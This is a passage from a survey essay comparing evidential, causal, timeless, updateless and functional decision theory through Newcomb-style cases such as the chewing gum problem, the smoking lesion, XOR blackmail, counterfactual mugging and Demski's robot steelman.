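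These totals conflict with the rules of the trial. The algorithm gives each soda to half the subjects, so a person who played a million times would drink the chocolate soda about half a million times, whatever she ate. She would earn an average of $500,000 a round by always eating chocolate and $501,000 by always eating vanilla. A commenter argued that if many subjects chose by applying a decision theory they had already adopted, their ice cream would not depend on their soda and the correlation would disappear. The author replied that the soda might influence which decision theory seems convincing, so that vanilla drinkers would find the causal arguments attractive and chocolate drinkers the evidential ones. That would preserve the correlation, but only by preventing half the subjects from following the advice.

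Yudkowsky also argued that EDT is inconsistent over time. Before drinking, an evidential agent would want to commit to vanilla, because a commitment made in advance is no evidence about which soda she will get. After drinking, she would want chocolate. The essay accepts this if she is the only one who can commit, but argues that she then faces a different problem from the earlier subjects, and their figures no longer apply to her. If they had all made binding commitments too and the 90% figures still held, committing to vanilla would itself be bad news, so she would commit to chocolate and still want it later.

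The second case avoids the inconsistency but is hard to make sense of. A soda cannot influence a commitment that someone made before drinking it, and an algorithm that ignores commitments would give the vanilla soda to half of the people who committed to chocolate. The correlation could persist only by luck or if the algorithm used the commitments to assign sodas, in which case it would be acting like Newcomb's predictor.

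The author says that the tickle defence changes the gum problem. In the original, CGTA makes people *choose* gum, whereas the defence assumes a gene that makes them *want* it. The author thinks it matters more what the people in the study knew. If they had never heard of a link between the gene and gum, then abstaining for evidential reasons is no evidence about your genes, and you should chew. If they knew what you know and reasoned as you do, you should abstain. The FAQ's story fits the first case better, since researchers discovered the gene only after people had been chewing for years. The author resists the conclusion that you should chew, because the subjects might have heard anecdotes about a hereditary taste for gum, but this is a weak reason to give up a protective medicine.

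### Managing the news

David Lewis's 1981 charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational" is unfair if taken literally. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* points out that a patient awaiting biopsy results cannot improve them by giving the hospital a false address, because hiding from a letter is no evidence about what it contains. EDT recommends an act for its news value only when a rational person would be more optimistic on learning that she had done it.

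EDT can still recommend ignorance in such cases. Take the woman who doesn't yet know whether she wants gum, and suppose that half of all people carry CGTA. If she examines her desires, she will chew gum whatever she finds, and her average risk is 48.5%. If she abstains without examining them, EDT puts her risk at 19.8%. As long as examining her desires is not itself evidence about the gene, she would rather remain ignorant of them. Anyone who advises her to abstain while her choice is still evidence about the gene has to accept this consequence.

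Critics also object, as in the HIV example, that EDT would have people choose treatments based on confounded correlations. One defender replies that a doctor who withholds a drug for evidential reasons learns nothing new about the patient, and would withhold it only on the word of a credible forecaster. The LessWrong post *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* goes further and defends the naive version of EDT. It points out that, before experiments had settled the cause, it would not have been irrational to quit smoking because of the correlation with cancer alone. But CDT also permits this, because the correlation made it more likely that smoking caused cancer. In the smoking lesion, the agent already knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer.

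A more qualified defence comes from a philosopher who favours one-boxing and once considered the smoking lesion a fairly decisive objection to EDT. EDT is attractive because it judges each act by the results you should expect if you do it. The philosopher also proposes testing a decision by practising with play money. In Newcomb's problem, you could try any trick you liked and the closed box would match your choice every time. For the smoking lesion, practising would mean being born repeatedly into a world where half of all people have the lesion, and never smoking. If the correlation holds, you are always born without the lesion despite the 50% rate, and abstaining looks less foolish. The philosopher suspects that the correlation would break down, in which case abstaining gains you nothing.

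This defence does not cover agents who don't know their own preferences even while acting on them, as in Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a repaired version of the case. The philosopher thinks EDT gets the wrong answer there, though another defender replies that the same ignorance can produce counterexamples to CDT. Overall, the philosopher leans weakly towards EDT over CDT, at least in theory.

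### A new case against EDT

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis about EDT but think Newcomb's problem is a poor way to prove the point. Functional decision theory (FDT), which tells you to choose the best output for the decision function you implement, also recommends taking one box, but not for the sake of good news. They therefore offer a case in which CDT and FDT give the same advice and EDT gives different advice. FDT treats predictors and lesions differently, and Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) recommends smoking.

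Kidnappers toss a fair coin in secret. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Meanwhile, he sees a light in each of two rounds. After heads, each light is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1, and after tails the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red, and he now sees red.

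If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that he faces torture. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, after a payment in the first rigged the light, so a red light tells him less. He may also be in the second round after a green light, which would make the odds even. His probability of torture is therefore below 90% if he pays, and EDT tells him to pay if he cares enough about the difference, even though paying cannot affect the coin.

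The calculation assumes that John's uncertainty about which round he is in can affect how likely he thinks torture is. Some philosophers deny this, and on their view paying makes no difference. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by adding a second coin that makes one of the lights bright and the other dim, so that no two rounds look alike. The probability of torture is then about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't.

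Isaacs and Levinstein compare paying to giving a migraine-warning service extra money to send false alarms, so that each alarm is less worrying. The tickle defence doesn't help, because what the red light means depends on what John chooses, and no earlier feeling screens off that dependence. Ahmed would reserve the word "ostrich-like" for theories that recommend manipulating beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that EDT doesn't recommend the pill, but whether EDT is called "ostrich-like" matters less than the fact that John gets nothing for his dollar.

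The case also separates two arguments for abstaining from gum. One is that abstainers live longer than chewers on average, and the other is that one should always choose the act that would be the best news. People who pay in John's position suffer torture exactly as often as people who don't, so someone who trusts averages could keep the dollar and still refuse the gum. But she could no longer defend her refusal with the second argument, because by that rule John should pay.

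## Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory: chew the gum and take one box

Anyone who wants to chew the gum and still take one box needs a rule that separates the two cases. Muehlhauser and crazy88 (2013) offer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) as such a rule in section 11.3 of the FAQ. A TDT agent reasons about causes much as a CDT agent does, but she chooses as if she were determining the result of the computation that her decision carries out. A computation here is a procedure considered apart from any particular brain or machine that performs it. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summarizes the rule as choosing as though you controlled the computation's logical output.

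The FAQ illustrates this with two perfect replicas of a person, who sit in identical rooms and face the same decision. Each makes her own choice, but both run the same computation, so under TDT each should act as if she were deciding for both. Omega's model of you in Newcomb's problem is almost a replica too. If your computation ends in "take one box", the model's does too, and the closed box is full. In the gum case, no copy of the chewer's reasoning affected whether she has CGTA, so she calculates as a CDT agent would, and chews.

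### Binding yourself in advance

Gibbard and Harper had said in passing that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Solomon's. Yudkowsky tries to show that even a causal agent should see a difference. If people could make resolutions they were unable to break, a causal agent who heard about Omega's game early enough would resolve to take one box, because her resolution would cause Omega to fill it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, being bound to one box is worth $990,000 and being bound to two is worth $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to bind herself. She would pay nothing to bind herself to abstain from gum, because no resolution can change her genes and she would only lose the gum's protection.

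The test gives one-boxers an answer to Nozick's question about how the cases differ. It also groups Oesterheld's two-boxing gene with the gum case, at least if Omega picked the gene without regard to anyone's reasoning. But it doesn't show that one-boxing is rational for someone who made no resolution. The causal theorist in section 11.4 of the FAQ agrees that becoming a one-boxer before Omega's prediction is wise, but still recommends taking both boxes afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of choice if, by its own standards, its followers should stop using it. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that consequence. A one-boxer who chews gum can be consistent without winning this argument, because the two commitments differ even under CDT.

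### Subjunctive dependence

*Functional Decision Theory* replaces TDT's informal talk of replicas with a named relation. In its version of the smoking lesion, the lesion causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of the people who have it, and 1% of everyone else gets the same cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and surviving at $1,000,000.

Suppose her probability of having the lesion is 0.9 if she smokes and 0.1 if she refrains. Her chance of survival is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99% = 10.8% if she smokes, and 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 99% = 89.2% if she refrains. An FDT agent uses the same probability of the lesion to evaluate both acts. If that probability is 0.5, her chance of survival is 50% either way, and her options differ only in the value of smoking.

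| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $109,000 | $892,000 |
| FDT | $501,000 | $500,000 |

A CDT agent with the same probability would get the same figures as the FDT agent. The two theories differ over predictors, because of what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two systems are subjunctively dependent when their behaviour depends on the same function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048, don't affect each other, but if one displays 7,336, you can expect the other to display it too. It would make no sense to imagine the sum being different on only one of them. If both calculators happen to be pink, however, you can easily imagine one being green and the other still being pink.

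An accurate predictor is like the second calculator because it works out what the agent's decision function will return. Errors weaken this relation but don't remove it. The lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision, and its correlation with smoking is more like the matching colours, except that it results from a common cause rather than coincidence.

The three theories can be written side by side. Let V be the value of the outcome, E its expectation, and F the output of the agent's decision function. The notation do(X = x), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting X to x and changing only what depends on X. The agent picks the act *a* that maximises

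- EDT: E(V | act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(F = a))

In Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent's graph has arrows from F to both her act and the prediction, so changing F changes both. In the smoking lesion, her graph has an arrow from F to her act but none from F to the cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from dominance in the same way. The two-boxer compares acts while holding the prediction fixed, which they liken to asking what would happen if a working calculator gave a different answer to the same sum. They point out that each theory has its own version of dominance. If we hold fixed only the states that don't depend on F, two-boxing no longer dominates, but smoking still does. Causal theorists will say the prediction should be held fixed because nobody can now change it, so the reply explains the FDT agent's choice without forcing them to agree.

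The paper's full calculation differs slightly from the simple one above. In it, the lesion makes people like smoking, people without the lesion would pay $1 to avoid smoking, and the agent cannot tell which preferences she has. She therefore runs one of two decision functions without knowing which. The function for people who like smoking determines her action only if she has the lesion, which has probability *p*, so an output of smoking raises her expected payoff by *p* × $1,000. If the other function's output is to refrain, the expected payoffs at *p* = 0.5 are $500,500 for smoking and $500,000 for refraining.

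None of this works until someone supplies the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to infer subjunctive dependence from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. For an ordinary lesion, it is easy to judge that the graph should have no arrow to cancer, but that judgement isn't part of the formula.

### The blackmail letter

The abstract of *Functional Decision Theory* lists the smoking lesion among the problems where FDT does better than EDT. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that the tickle defence, or Jeffrey's test of supposing that you have already decided, gives a version of EDT that smokes, though it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Later they also accept that a population of EDT agents would not produce the correlation the problem assumes. For the correlation to hold, the agent has to live among people who decide differently from her, and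 she must not know this or her own desires. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it.

Their replacement is XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. She receives the letter.

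Under EDT she pays. Given the letter, paying implies that the house is sound and costs her $1,000, while refusing implies termites and a loss of $1,000,000. The tickle defence doesn't help, because even if she knows her desires perfectly, paying still implies that the house is sound. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who would pay lose 99% × $1,000 + 1% × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while people who would refuse lose $10,000.

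CDT and FDT agents both refuse. The CDT agent reasons that her decision can't affect whether the house has termites. The FDT agent agrees, but also reasons that a different decision would have changed whether the letter arrived.

This is a better case against EDT than the lesion, since a defender cannot blame the result on the agent's lack of self-knowledge. But it lacks the common cause of the agent's choice and her misfortune that made the medical cases interesting. An evidential agent who pays the blackmailer may still chew the gum if she knows she wants it.

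### Does an updateless agent need causes?

TDT also loses in one of the FAQ's cases, called counterfactual mugging. Omega has tossed a coin and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would pay the $100 in this situation. A TDT agent refuses, because she knows how the coin landed and has nothing to gain by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays, because she keeps to the policy that looked best before the toss.

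That still leaves open whether she should judge a policy by its effects or by how good it would be to learn that she has it. Abram Demski calls the two options updateless CDT and updateless EDT. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski says that this community has usually aimed for a form of updateless CDT, but doubts that anyone has made an adequate case for it. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* proposes building evidential reasoning into TDT and UDT, so being updateless does not by itself commit anyone to chewing gum.

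XOR blackmail doesn't settle the matter, because an evidential agent who chooses her policy before any letter arrives will refuse to pay without using any notion of cause. She compares an average loss of $10,990 if she pays with $10,000 if she refuses. Demski suspected that most supposed arguments for causal reasoning could be answered the same way, and rejected the original smoking lesion for the same reason as Yudkowsky and Soares. The "steelman" is an attempt to repair the case so that the correlation still holds among evidential agents.

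It concerns two types of robot, made in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Each robot calculates with its own preferences, but the part of it that holds beliefs cannot access those preferences, and the robot cannot watch itself calculate, which blocks the tickle defence. Every robot also has a small chance of trying an act at random, so a few of each type always smoke.

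If the evidential robots smoked only at random, smoking would not indicate a robot's type, and the smoke-lovers would start to smoke deliberately. But if they all did, smoking would be a near-certain sign of destruction, and they would stop. They therefore smoke just often enough that the bad news cancels the pleasure. A commenter calculated that, with equal numbers of each type and very little random smoking, smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the others. A robot that smokes is then 60% likely to be a smoke-lover, against about 50% for one that refrains. Since destruction means a loss of 100, this difference of 10 percentage points cancels the whole benefit of smoking.

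Causal smoke-lovers smoke, and gain 10 whether or not the hunter comes for them. Choosing a policy early doesn't help the evidential robots, since Demski finds no earlier state of ignorance from which the problem would look different. So this case, unlike the blackmail, seems to require causal reasoning. Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, but thinks that AI systems could plausibly have the same flaw and that it is a fair model of how people can be ignorant of their own values.

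Another commenter changed the robots' preferences to show that the same flaw can make CDT fail. In this version, smoke-lovers get +10 from smoking if they are about to be destroyed and −90 if they aren't, other robots get −100 from smoking in any case, and refraining is worth 0 to everyone. A smoke-lover that follows CDT assigns a 50% probability to being a smoke-lover, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and refrains. But the hunter is going to destroy it, so smoking would have gained it 10. A smoke-lover that follows evidential decision theory reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, concludes that its own smoking would mean it is a smoke-lover, and smokes.

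The commenter blames the robots' design. A smoke-lover recognizes that it may be the other type, but it evaluates that possibility using a smoke-lover's preferences. If it evaluated each possibility using the preferences it would have in that case, its choice would provide no evidence about its type, and neither problem would arise.

A third commenter defended CDT by changing the story to one in which a magic sword benefits good people and torments evil ones, and nobody knows which they are. A person who thinks she is probably evil should leave the sword alone, even if she is secretly good. This is persuasive if she has no further evidence, but the evidential robot claims that its inclination to smoke is further evidence. Demski called the counterexample excellent and sketched a rule under which the agent smokes in both cases. The agent treats an act as evidence of its type, then compares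 that act with the alternative for an agent of the same type. Demski found this rule too ad hoc to be satisfying.

Demski connects the robots to an idea close to the tickle defence. If an ideal agent could condition on everything that feeds into her decision, EDT and CDT would agree. An agent who cannot do this will make mistakes under EDT, which CDT corrects by cutting the links that full self-knowledge would have screened off. Eells used the same idea to show that EDT can do without causes, but Demski uses it to explain why an agent with limited self-knowledge might need them. Demski returned to the agreement between the theories in an October 2017 post, *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*. A ratifiable choice is one that passes Jeffrey's test.

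### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, and published his main complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One complaint is that FDT's central calculation is undefined. An FDT agent asks what would happen if her decision function returned something that it mathematically can't return. By the ordinary rules of mathematical proof, anything follows from a false statement of that kind, so if FDT returned "two boxes", the closed box would both be empty and contain a million. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap, and answer that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be false. This helps somewhat with an agent who doesn't yet know what she will decide, but it doesn't provide a method for doing the calculation.

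The gap matters less for the gum problem than for Newcomb's problem. However we interpret the supposition that FDT recommends abstaining, CGTA would presumably be just as common, so FDT can give the same answer as CDT, which is to chew.

Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better than others. Someone who already faces a blackmailer usually does better by paying a small sum than by refusing and being ruined. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes the blackmail they never receive. One reader objected that if the predictor is perfect, an FDT agent never faces such a threat. Schwarz replied that the predictors in these examples are fallible. Defenders of EDT can insist on comparing people by what they actually choose, and then people who abstain from gum do better than those who chew it. FDT therefore wins in the medical cases only by a standard that evidential theorists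 reject. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, takes success more seriously as a test but denies that EDT passes it, because evidential agents get rich in Newcomb problems but their success doesn't generalise.

Schwarz's most awkward example for FDT is Procreation. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you are sure that having one would make you miserable. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might not have had you, and you would rather exist in misery than not exist. So under FDT you should have the child, although your decision cannot affect your own birth. A CDT agent in your position would remain childless and be happier.

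### A gene that changes how people reason

Procreation is also relevant to the version of the chewing gum problem in which the gene affects reasoning instead of desire. Eells's assumption excludes such a gene, but Yudkowsky thinks the correlation is hard to explain without one. In a population of causal agents, or of evidential agents who know their desires, everyone would chew once the studies came out, and chewing would not be evidence about anyone's genes.

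Yudkowsky therefore imagines a world in which most people are evidential agents by instinct and avoid gum. This harms carriers of CGTA, until a mutation spreads that gives only carriers a different decision procedure, X, which leads them to chew it. When Louie, one of these carriers, chooses gum, his choice is excellent evidence that he has the gene. No desire screens off that evidence, because the gene works through the procedure he uses to decide.

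Under TDT, Louie asks what would happen if X returned "don't chew". Every carrier runs X, so all of them would abstain. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign of good genes, and the carriers' death rate would rise from 89% to 99%. The naive evidential thought, "if only I abstained, I would probably lack the gene", requires X to return one answer for Louie and another for everyone else who runs it, so Louie chews. This is a good argument, and it works even if Louie can't tell what he wants.

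The case for chewing depends on holding fixed who runs X. In Yudkowsky's story the mutation spread because X made carriers chew. If X had recommended abstaining, the mutation would have given carriers no advantage, and the people who run X might not be carriers. If Louie adds this link to his diagram, he has some reason to abstain, just as the agent in Procreation has some reason to have a child. Evolution did respond to what X recommends, and without a general account of subjunctive dependence, TDT and FDT give Louie no principled reason to leave the link out, though doing so seems sensible because evolution is not a predictor in the ordinary sense. A causal agent can ignore the link because nothing Louie decides now can affect how the mutation spread.
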